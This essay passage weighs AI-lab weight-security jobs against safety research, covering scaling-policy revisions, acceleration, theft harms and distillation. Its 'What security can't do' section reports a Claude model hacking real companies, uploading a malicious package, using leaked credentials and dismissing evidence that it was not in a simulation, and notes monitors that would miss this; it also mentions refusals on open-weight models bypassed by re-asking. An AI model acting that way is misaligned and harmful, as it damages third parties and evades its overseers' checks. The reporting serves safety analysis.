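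He is cautious because he thinks an employee will, to a first approximation, strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If the institution does net harm, the employee should expect to do net harm too, unless their particular work does enough good to outweigh it. But he thinks some people he knows are right to work at companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

A security engineer could make the same argument, and in one respect it would be easier to defend. Carlsmith concedes that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would help only a little. Limiting access to the weights doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

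Other parts of his reasoning apply less well to a security job. He agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and that he could otherwise publish freely if he made clear he wasn't speaking for the company. A security engineer's most useful knowledge is about the company's weaknesses, which no employer would let them publish.

Greg Colbourn, commenting on the post, said it read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". That is a little unfair, since someone can believe that a wiser world would stop a company and still think that someone should help make the company safer in this one. But the comment points to a real weakness of judging case by case. The person judging would also get the salary, and a thoughtful enough person can find reasons to take almost any job. Carlsmith tries to guard against this by keeping his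 finances comfortable enough to leave, and says he would admit the mistake if taking the job turned out to be wrong.

### How the two jobs compare

| Question | Guarding weights | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Can the work make models more useful? | Hardly at all directly | Often |
| Does the company want it? | Yes, until it costs too much | Most reliably when it helps the product |
| Can anyone check the results? | Yes, for single controls | Only in part |
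| What does the business push for? | Fewer delays for researchers | Better products and a good image |
| Does it require a job at a lab? | Yes, for the daily work | Only for some projects |
| Does it help anyone outside? | Through shared standards, if at all | Yes, if the lab publishes it |
| How large is the possible gain? | Large, but it mostly buys time | Possibly much larger |

#### Dual use

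Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research with a second use. Critics say it led to ChatGPT's success, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Defenders reply that simpler training would have worked nearly as well, so the technique didn't change much.

One of the experts 80,000 Hours surveyed argued that aligning a language model makes it more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world, and that this understanding is generally seen as a key source of the danger. On this view, a safety researcher who makes a chatbot more helpful does less harm than an engineer who makes training more efficient, though a more popular chatbot may still attract money for both kinds of work. Another expert warned that even work that only improves safety can backfire if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held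 back.

Apart from any effect on speed, alignment methods could also be misused. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail may make catastrophic misuse more likely, because they also work for people with bad intentions. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use such methods for censorship. Neither paper argues for stopping alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats the size of the effect as an open empirical question and suggests looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such fine control.

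Safety researchers have a reason to want good security. If a lab learns to make a very capable model do exactly what its operator wants, a thief with the weights and the method could control the model just as well.

In a survey of the security problems that advanced AI raises, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving lists two ways that better security might increase risk. It could concentrate power in the hands of whoever owns the best models, and it could lead a rival state that can't steal a model to attack instead. An engineer who worries most about one company or country dominating the rest has more reason to worry about these risks than about any effect on the speed of research.

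#### Goodwill and commercial pressure

A company is more likely to support safety research that improves its product or image. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns of incentives to produce work that suits the "vibe" a lab's leaders want, rather than what would be most scientifically useful. It also warns of safety-washing, in which a lab uses research for publicity even though the work does nothing for safety or mostly helps capabilities. Researchers may find this difficult to notice and even more difficult to prevent.

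A security engineer's work is less useful for a lab's publicity than a safety researcher's, and the engineer is instead under pressure not to get in the way. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes lab security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development.

Carlsmith is wary of any plan to do good at Anthropic that depends on the company accepting a large commercial loss. That caution applies to both security and safety research jobs. He mentions the criticism that Anthropic weakened its requirements on weight theft so that they no longer covered employees with access to the weights. He hadn't looked into it closely and thought the change might have been reasonable, but he took it as a sign of how little a voluntary policy can guarantee. A safety researcher whose tests are supposed to trigger a delay relies on the same kind of policy.

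#### Checking the results

Ordinary AI research succeeds when a model does something new. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that alignment researchers instead have to show what nobody can make a model do, even when users try to break it or conditions differ from those in the test. If a model behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests, the failures in the other 0.1 percent are more informative.

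Like alignment researchers, security engineers have to prove a negative, because securing one way into a system doesn't show that the others are secure. But security engineers can at least test the system they are defending, whereas a model may behave differently when an alignment researcher is testing it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that when labs use AI to speed up their own research, safety progress may be harder to accelerate than capabilities progress because it is harder to measure. If so, AI might take over routine security checks sooner than it takes over judging whether an alignment method works, and human safety researchers would stay scarce for longer. This is speculative, but security work is easier to check, and that advantage could also make human security engineers less necessary.

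#### Access, and who benefits

Safety researchers join labs partly for unreleased models and computing power, which help some projects much more than others. Testing a method for supervising a model that outperforms people is much easier with the best model available, but theoretical work may not need either resource. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that most promising approaches began outside the labs, which later adopted them. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators.

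Someone who wants to guard a lab's weights day to day has little choice but to work for the lab or one of its suppliers.

Safety researchers can help more people than security engineers can, because they can publish much more of their work without helping thieves. A published method for catching deceptive models is available to every lab, including those that would never have paid for the research. But labs don't publish everything, and some teams work with outsiders more than others. At Anthropic, the alignment science team does this much more than the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models.

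### What security can't do

Security cannot give a model the right goals. In 2026 several Claude models that nobody had stolen broke into real companies' computers. An outside firm had built exercises in which the models had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking a target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises wrongly and they did.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, according to Anthropic's September assessment. It found a disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints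 that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned, so a good security engineer could have prevented it. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

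Training seems to have helped as well. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic couldn't trace the problem to a single cause, but it found that more alignment training reduced the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. It calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense".

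A lab could keep a misaligned model locked away, but then it couldn't use the model for the work it was trained to do. Once the model is writing the company's code or answering millions of customers, it can do harm with access that the company deliberately gave it. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect many defences against state attackers to work against it too, but the first draft of their SL5 standard includes no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

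Security people often describe their work as a way to gain time. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the SL5 Task Force's senior director, says one of the group's aims is to contain the risk of losing control of AI while others develop technical solutions to alignment. That time is valuable only if somebody uses it for safety research.

Chaver argues that security is most important if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment, and that it depends less on how future AI works than much safety research does. Chaver also lists an objection he considers reasonable, that a truly superintelligent AI would get past any defence, so only alignment matters in the end. That might well be true, but it is a poor reason to neglect earlier models, which people could steal and which might do much of the alignment research.

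Safety research therefore has the larger possible gain. If it succeeds, people can use very powerful AI without risking everything. But Carlsmith spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he could find and summed it up as getting lucky or having AI solve the problem, and no single researcher is likely to improve those prospects much. A security engineer is more likely to make a definite contribution, though it is less likely to be decisive.

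Few people can choose freely between the two. A cloud security specialist who switched to alignment would leave years of experience unused, and an alignment researcher would take a long time to become a good security engineer. 80,000 Hours says it is much easier to teach a security professional about AI than to teach an AI expert about security, and that organisations working on AI safety are short of security experience. Lab safety teams, however, have far more applicants than places. For someone who already has security skills, those skills and the shortage of them probably matter more than which field offers the greatest potential impact.

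### Security work outside the labs

Someone who thinks security is valuable but objects to working for a lab can do security work elsewhere. In Chaver's account of how ideas normally reach labs, a policy organisation identifies a problem and proposes a strategy, engineers turn the proposal into something usable, and labs adopt it because of a sale, an industry standard or a law. Each stage needs security people, and only some of them have to work for a lab.

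RAND does the first kind of work. Its security levels now appear in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most lab engineers will never have that much influence over a competitor. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to get American AI systems to the highest level. Such a proposal can address problems that no lab controls, but it won't protect any weights until someone carries it out.

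Government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, can test models and press companies to improve. 80,000 Hours notes that these institutes have trouble competing with lab salaries. This could make a good applicant more valuable there.

The SL5 Task Force is closer to engineering. It brings together lab staff, chip makers, data-centre operators and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. An engineer at one lab might struggle to get a chip maker to change its designs, but a group that includes several labs has more bargaining power. Another option is to work at a company such as Irregular, which develops and sells security technology for AI.

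Chaver thinks that engineering outside the labs is underdeveloped. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on a shortlist of neglected problems, including weight theft, misuse, verification of computing power and containment of AI systems. Many of them do this work part-time, so they amount to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. The estimate comes from what Chaver calls a relatively shallow investigation and probably misses work that isn't public, but even double that number would be small.

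The chief risk of these jobs is that nobody uses the results. A lab engineer can fix a permission directly, but the author of a standard may wait years for a lab to adopt it, and the labs may change their systems in the meantime. 80,000 Hours also warns that people in this field often get little supervision or feedback, but says that pay at nonprofits can be surprisingly close to pay in other security jobs.

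Outside work makes a lab look more respectable only if the lab can advertise the connection, and it leaves people freer to criticise. It could still contribute to acceleration, since a standard that makes strong security cheaper might also make it easier for labs to continue developing AI.

Safety researchers have more options outside the labs, including Redwood Research, the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, and universities. Outsiders can sometimes get deep access too, if a lab agrees to it. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to let METR investigate the Claude incidents independently for at least eight weeks, with access to a wide range of records and to employees who may share confidential information.

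The choice needn't be permanent. Chaver thinks working on a lab's security team can meaningfully improve someone's later policy work. 80,000 Hours cautions that governments and independent evaluators may be uneasy about hiring former lab staff, especially those who still own shares. Anyone planning to move from a lab to a government institute has reason to consider this before accepting shares.

### A test in days

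Measuring the costs and benefits of a security job in days makes them easier to compare. The following test is the earlier inequality with both kinds of harm counted as lost days of preparation for very powerful AI. It is a simplification that none of the people discussed here uses, and its numbers are invented. The hire helps on balance if

(fall in the chance of theft) × (days of preparation a theft would cost) > (days of acceleration the job causes)

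Suppose one more engineer makes a theft 0.1 percentage points less likely, and a theft would shorten the time available to prepare by 180 days. The expected gain is 0.001 × 180 = 0.18 days, or a little over four hours. If the engineer's work also speeds AI up by 0.05 days, the net gain is 0.13 days, but if it speeds AI up by 0.5 days, there is a net loss of 0.32 days. To offset half a day of acceleration, the engineer would have to make a theft about 0.28 percentage points less likely, or a theft would have to shorten preparation time by 500 days.

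A safety researcher can use a similar calculation. If a researcher has a 1 percent chance of finding a method that saves 100 days of work on making AI safe, the expected gain is one day, which would outweigh speeding AI up by half a day. A safety job can therefore speed AI up more than a security job and still be the better choice, but only if the estimated chance of success is realistic, which nobody can check in advance.

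The test measures only lost time, which is a serious limitation. If terrorists used a stolen model to make a weapon, many people could die without any change in when very powerful AI arrives. The test also leaves out sabotage and the good an engineer might do by containing the lab's own models, so it probably undervalues security work. But it also leaves out some points against that work, namely the respectability an employee lends the company and the chance that better security concentrates power or provokes an attack.

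The test also counts all days equally. A day of preparation is probably worth more once labs have nearly dangerous models to study than it is now. 80,000 Hours points out that delaying progress today could make later progress faster and more dangerous, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime. If that is right, speeding up progress by a day now takes away less than a day of useful preparation, and the test underrates lab jobs of every kind.

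Finally, even a job that passes the test is the wrong one to take if another job would do more good. An engineer who would gain the world 0.13 days at a lab, but half a day by working on standards that several labs adopt, should work on the standards. Carlsmith thought that if he left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be that he could do better work somewhere else.

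## Does security work speed up AI development?

Guarding a model's weights doesn't make the model any better, so a security engineer can speed up AI only indirectly. Even a small effect could matter. The engineer in the earlier example gave the world 0.18 extra days of preparation, or about four hours, and would do net harm by bringing very powerful AI forward by more than that.

Better security might speed up AI development by letting a lab train its next model sooner, or by protecting the income that pays for research. It might slow development down by making researchers' work harder. It also leaves rivals with less to steal, which could speed development up or slow it down.

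### What Anthropic promised

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be, and committed to stronger security before it trained any model at the third level. That security had to make theft unlikely by criminals, terrorists and industrial spies, and impossible for states "without significant expense". Anthropic promised to pause training if its ability to build models outran its security, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. During a pause, staff would work on the security and other measures needed for training to resume.

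Anthropic only sketched the fourth level, at which stealing a model should be prohibitively costly even for a state helped by many of the company's employees and by the model itself. The company expected meeting this standard to require new research and several years of planning.

The list of versions that Anthropic keeps on its website shows how the promise changed:

| Version | What Anthropic promised about security |
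|---|---|
| September 2023 (1.0) | No training at the third level until most thieves are unlikely to succeed and states would have to spend heavily |
| October 2024 (2.0) | The same kind of pause, but the standard no longer covers states that single Anthropic out |
| March 2025 (2.1) | For a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, security that can stop theft by states |
| May 2025 (2.2) | The third-level standard no longer covers employees who can get access to systems that process the weights |
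| February 2026 (3.0) | Security against states becomes a recommendation to the whole industry |
| July 2026 (3.4) | Still a recommendation; Anthropic's own plan is to keep at least its third-level protections and research stronger ones |

The clearest evidence that security staff can enable a lab to continue developing a new model is a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic would track a model's abilities during training and stop if the model became capable enough to need third-level security that wasn't yet in place. According to the footnote, meeting the security standard was "alone sufficient to continue training", so unfinished protections against misuse by customers could delay the model's release but not its training.

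Anthropic narrowed this standard in the same month that it first applied it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The version of 14 May 2025 excluded anyone with access to the systems that process the weights, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to apply, so an outsider can't tell how much the deadline influenced it.

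The 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic (2026) said that it had met the third-level standard at a reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose, so it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

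Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends security of roughly SL4 for every developer whose models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It promised "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and had launched the first projects by April.

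Anthropic still makes a firmer promise to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk, including the risk from stolen weights, was under control, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every rival with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good. Elsewhere it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

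### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability. Models with "Critical" capability also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. But OpenAI hadn't yet specified the controls for Critical models, so the company itself would decide which controls were sufficient once it had such a model.

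In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had Critical hacking ability, so it put much of the work with Astra on hold until security improved. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But eWeek also reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework during the pause, so the company was revising its rules while it tried to meet them.

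Google DeepMind's promise was looser than Anthropic's original one. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each of its danger thresholds and said the whole field should apply these levels as a minimum. Its 2026 framework still lets the company use weaker security if it matches its competitors. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher standard for misuse risks but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

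When security lagged, or looked likely to lag, OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic changed its requirement. OpenAI's pause is imperfect evidence about weight security, since theft wasn't the company's main concern. Anthropic's list of policy changes includes no halt in training because of weak security, though such a list might omit one. The company says it made the 2026 change before reaching the levels concerned, so nobody has seen whether it would have stopped.

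Laws could make the requirements harder to change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic describes such laws mainly as requiring developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which is weaker than setting a security level. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mostly on the EU code and calls for security of at least SL3.

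Recent security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) ("Concern in the US"), an Israeli summary of a Financial Times story. A legal minimum of SL3 would therefore require little more than the labs already have, but a minimum of SL4 could delay their next models for a long time.

### If the requirement is firm, and if it isn't

Rob Wiblin put this problem to Anthropic's Nick Joseph in an interview that 80,000 Hours republished in March 2025. Wiblin imagined that Anthropic's policy forbade training a better model because China or Russia might steal it, while less careful companies carried on. After months or years of this, Anthropic would have to take the risk or become irrelevant.

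Joseph expected the policy to require a trade-off between security and productivity, not zero risk. At the extreme, only one person might have access to the model. He accepted that even this might not be enough, and that Anthropic might be unable to train the model. He saw this as another way a company can fail, like failing to build a better model. Wiblin replied that the policy would be usable only if governments paid for better computer security. Joseph thought he might be more optimistic. He hoped that once a model was really dangerous, Anthropic could demonstrate the danger clearly enough to win support for a pause.

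Less than a year later, Anthropic's explanation for the rewrite supported Wiblin more than Joseph, because the clear moment Joseph was counting on had not arrived. The company had found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. That left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act, and the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

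This leaves critics and defenders of security jobs with the same dilemma. If a lab would stop training until it met its security requirement, security staff help it to start again. If the lab would change the requirement instead, security staff don't make the next model possible, because the lab would train it anyway, but the requirement doesn't slow the lab down either.

Critics who say that security engineers enable labs to build more dangerous models assume that the labs would otherwise wait, as do people who hope that strict security standards will slow the race. Refusing a security job in order to delay a lab makes sense only if the lab would accept the delay rather than rewrite its policy, and Anthropic's record gives little reason to expect that for the hardest requirements.

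The answer is probably somewhere between the two cases. Labs seem to keep a requirement when they can meet it without giving up too much, and to soften it when they can't. Anthropic met its third-level standard but turned the higher levels into recommendations. Security staff are therefore most likely to speed up the next model when the required improvement is achievable. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could restart each job once its engineers had brought it up to the new standard. OpenAI said it was prioritizing safety and alignment work, so the first jobs to benefit weren't necessarily the ones that make models more capable.

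As an invented example, suppose a lab has to complete 300 engineer-months of security work before its next training run, and has 50 engineers to do it, so the work will take six months. If the work divided evenly, a fifty-first engineer would save about three and a half days. But the lab may also be waiting for chips or data, or may drop the requirement. If there is a 5 percent chance that security work is holding up the run, the expected acceleration is about 0.18 days, which would cancel the whole benefit in the earlier example.

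This almost certainly overstates the harm, because a delay at one lab doesn't stop the others. If very powerful AI could come from any of several companies, delaying one of them by three days postpones its arrival by much less than that. Still, the effect isn't obviously negligible, and it would be larger for a small security team with a deadline than for a big team without one.

### Revenue

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to treat model weights as "core intellectual property". A lab that keeps sole control of its best model can charge for it and spend some of the money on training the next one, so a security engineer who prevents a theft protects that income.

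Any one security engineer probably has only a small effect on the speed of AI development. In the earlier example, filling a security vacancy saved the company $10 million on average. Before subtracting the engineer's salary, that would cover a little over two hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

A theft might also cost a lab less revenue than one would expect. A bank or a hospital is unlikely to rent a stolen model from a criminal gang, and a foreign intelligence service that took one would probably keep quiet about it. The theft would do more damage if the weights reached a competitor in a country where the lab couldn't sue. Investors might value a lab less if it couldn't protect its main asset, but there is no public estimate of how much security affects what labs can raise.

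People also disagree about whether protecting a lab's income is bad. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's continued development passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept Anthropic in a position to do useful things. Someone who accepts this will count the extra revenue as a benefit of security work, while someone who thinks Anthropic makes the AI race worse will count it as a harm, though one to which any single employee contributes little.

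### Slower research

Strict controls slow researchers down, which is the main way security work might delay powerful AI. OpenAI's August pause is the best-documented example.

The labs' behaviour also suggests that strict security would slow them down. If the strongest controls didn't hinder researchers, a company with billions of dollars at stake would presumably have adopted more of them. Anthropic writes that its goals for security and other safeguards can require sacrifices and be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". ynet also reports that stronger security could cost the companies a lot. Managers seem to believe that it would slow their research, which they know better than outsiders do.

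But their reluctance doesn't show how large the delay would be. Labs are also short of experienced security staff, and some of the hardware that SL5 needs doesn't exist yet. A company might put off a control for either reason, even if the control would barely slow its researchers.

Holden Karnofsky suggested in 80,000 Hours' collection that governments should arguably make labs treat all their models as top-secret information. That would mean disconnected networks and other measures he called "incredibly painful". Such a rule might slow AI development considerably. But the security jobs that labs advertise mostly involve controls the company has already accepted, and those are the least likely to slow its researchers.

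A good engineer may reduce the delay. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give researchers easy-to-use tools that didn't need direct access to the weights. If the lab was going to restrict access anyway, an engineer who builds a better tool lets researchers work faster than they would with a clumsy one. But if the lab would otherwise have left access open, the engineer may make the weights safer and the research slightly slower.

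### Fewer leaks

A stolen model could help another developer catch up. In 2023, Anthropic suggested that a fourth-level model might be one whose weights would give "a massive boost" to a malicious AI programme. Preventing the theft would then slow that programme down. This benefit is still a prediction, because there is no public case of a developer catching up by stealing a frontier lab's private weights.

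Weight security also can't hold followers back much. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders are open-weight, so anyone can study them without stealing anything. A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. Followers can also catch up through distillation and published research.

If security does hold followers back, it could either slow the leader down or speed it up. A lab with a safe lead can spend longer on testing. Anthropic's current policy gives this idea some support, because its promise to delay a model that can automate AI research applies when the company is clearly ahead. A theft that let a rival catch up would release Anthropic from that promise, so in this case guarding the weights would help to limit the leader's speed.

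But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and competitors rarely reveal what they are about to build. A leading lab that hasn't made such a promise may use the time to get further ahead, and competitors that can't steal a model may spend more on building their own. A government that sees a foreign company increasing its lead might also invest heavily in domestic labs.

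### What the evidence supports about speed

| Possible effect | Direction | What is on record | What is still a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the way for the next model | Faster | Policies that made training wait for security; OpenAI's paused jobs | Whether a lab would hold to a requirement it couldn't soon meet |
| Protecting revenue | Faster | Labs treat weights as valuable property | How much income a theft would cost, and how much of it would have gone into research |
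| Slowing researchers | Slower | OpenAI's delays; labs' own statements about the trade-off | How much delay ordinary weight protection causes |
| Preventing leaks | Unclear | Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead | Whether theft would help followers much, and what leaders would do with a longer lead |

Nobody has measured these effects together, and it isn't known whether security work speeds up or slows down AI development on balance. OpenAI's pause is evidence for both, because the new security standard delayed research and the engineers who met it ended the delay.

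The effect on speed may also differ between jobs at the same company. An engineer who joins when a training run is waiting for a security review probably speeds the lab up. An engineer who persuades the company to adopt a control that no policy required, such as a much lower egress limit, probably slows it down a little. Both make the weights harder to steal. The claim that security work causes no acceleration is too strong, but the evidence doesn't show that it causes much.

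## How much harm would a stolen model do?

A security engineer who speeds up AI development slightly still reduces risk if a theft would do enough harm. The harm depends on what the thief could do with the stolen model that they couldn't do with a free one, and on how long that advantage would last.

### What a thief gets that a customer doesn't

A lab's safeguards can hinder attempts to copy a model's skills. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also called Z.ai, tried in 2026 to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model. The safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model, which its staff thought had weaker protection.

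A thief with Fable's weights could have carried on, because the model's refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and they are easy to get around. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the hacking abilities of open-weight models and found that safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

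The weights are also a good base for further training. Labs hide most of a model's step-by-step reasoning from customers because it is so useful for training other models, and Anthropic describes Chinese companies making extensive efforts to extract it. Someone who runs the model privately can read all of its reasoning, generate as many training examples as their chips allow, and use the model to help design its successor.

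Thieves can also steal models that the public has never used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three powerful internal models") reports that Anthropic had unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the newest public version of Fable. A rival can't copy such a model by sending it questions through fake accounts, because the public has no access to it.

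### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both discoveries came from testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

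Three US agencies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat from the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found, but a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

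Earlier work was less alarming. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic could publish both because neither affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

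Withholding the methods gives much less protection if someone steals the model that found the weaknesses. The thief could use the model to search for them again, already knowing that they exist. The companies haven't disclosed how much computing power or expert guidance the original work took, so repeating it might still be difficult. A thief could instead steal the researchers' notes, which are small enough to fit under any egress limit.

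The damage would shrink as organisations moved to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the flaws. Both companies plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing the old ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). But he was writing before the December announcement, and many organisations will take longer to switch than two AI labs. Even after everyone had switched, an intelligence service could still read messages it had stored from before.

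A stolen model can be very valuable because of a capability nobody knew it had when they trained it. A lab that relies only on a model's test scores to decide how well to guard it may therefore protect it too weakly at first.

### Copying abilities without the weights

The simplest reason to think a theft would matter less is that Chinese companies already get much of what they want through distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six of them: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its open-weight Kimi K3.

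Anthropic's own figures show how quickly this has grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, counted more than 16 million exchanges by three companies through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was attributing far more than that to Alibaba alone:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
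| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their own customers' questions to Claude and saved the answers for training, without telling the customers which model was replying. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in portraying their progress as copying, but the agencies' account broadly matches Anthropic's.

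Distillation also spreads some of the same dangers as theft, and even perfect protection of the weights doesn't prevent it. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject.

But a distilled model is usually weaker than the original, and the copying takes millions of requests that a lab can detect and block. Anthropic had seen no such attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Stealing weights would also become more attractive if distillation became harder. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes American efforts in November to cut off distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips at once. A Chinese company that had relied on all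 three would have more reason to want the weights.

### How fast stolen weights lose value

Anyone can download a model that is only months behind the best. Open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in the middle of the year, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

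This limits the harm of a theft to the period before a free model can do the same things. If free models catch up six months after a model's release, someone who steals it on release day gets a six-month lead over everyone using free models. Stealing it three months before release gives a nine-month lead, and stealing it five months after release gives only a one-month lead. Security staff can therefore prevent the most harm by guarding a lab's newest models, especially unreleased ones.

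The gap is an average and may not hold for the most dangerous abilities. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and the institute said it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them. Open-weight models may keep up partly by distilling closed ones, in which case the gap would also grow if labs managed to stop distillation.

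Newer methods also make a stolen model cheaper to replace, so a company that steals one to save money has to use it soon. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if a lab spent $600 million on computing for a training run, a competitor could match the result for about $100 million a year later and for less than $17 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

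Progress may have become faster still. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting text, measured after pretraining but before any further training. Since early 2026 this error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. But the error is a poor guide to what a finished model can do, so its faster fall doesn't show that stolen weights lose value seven times faster. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same error, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability.

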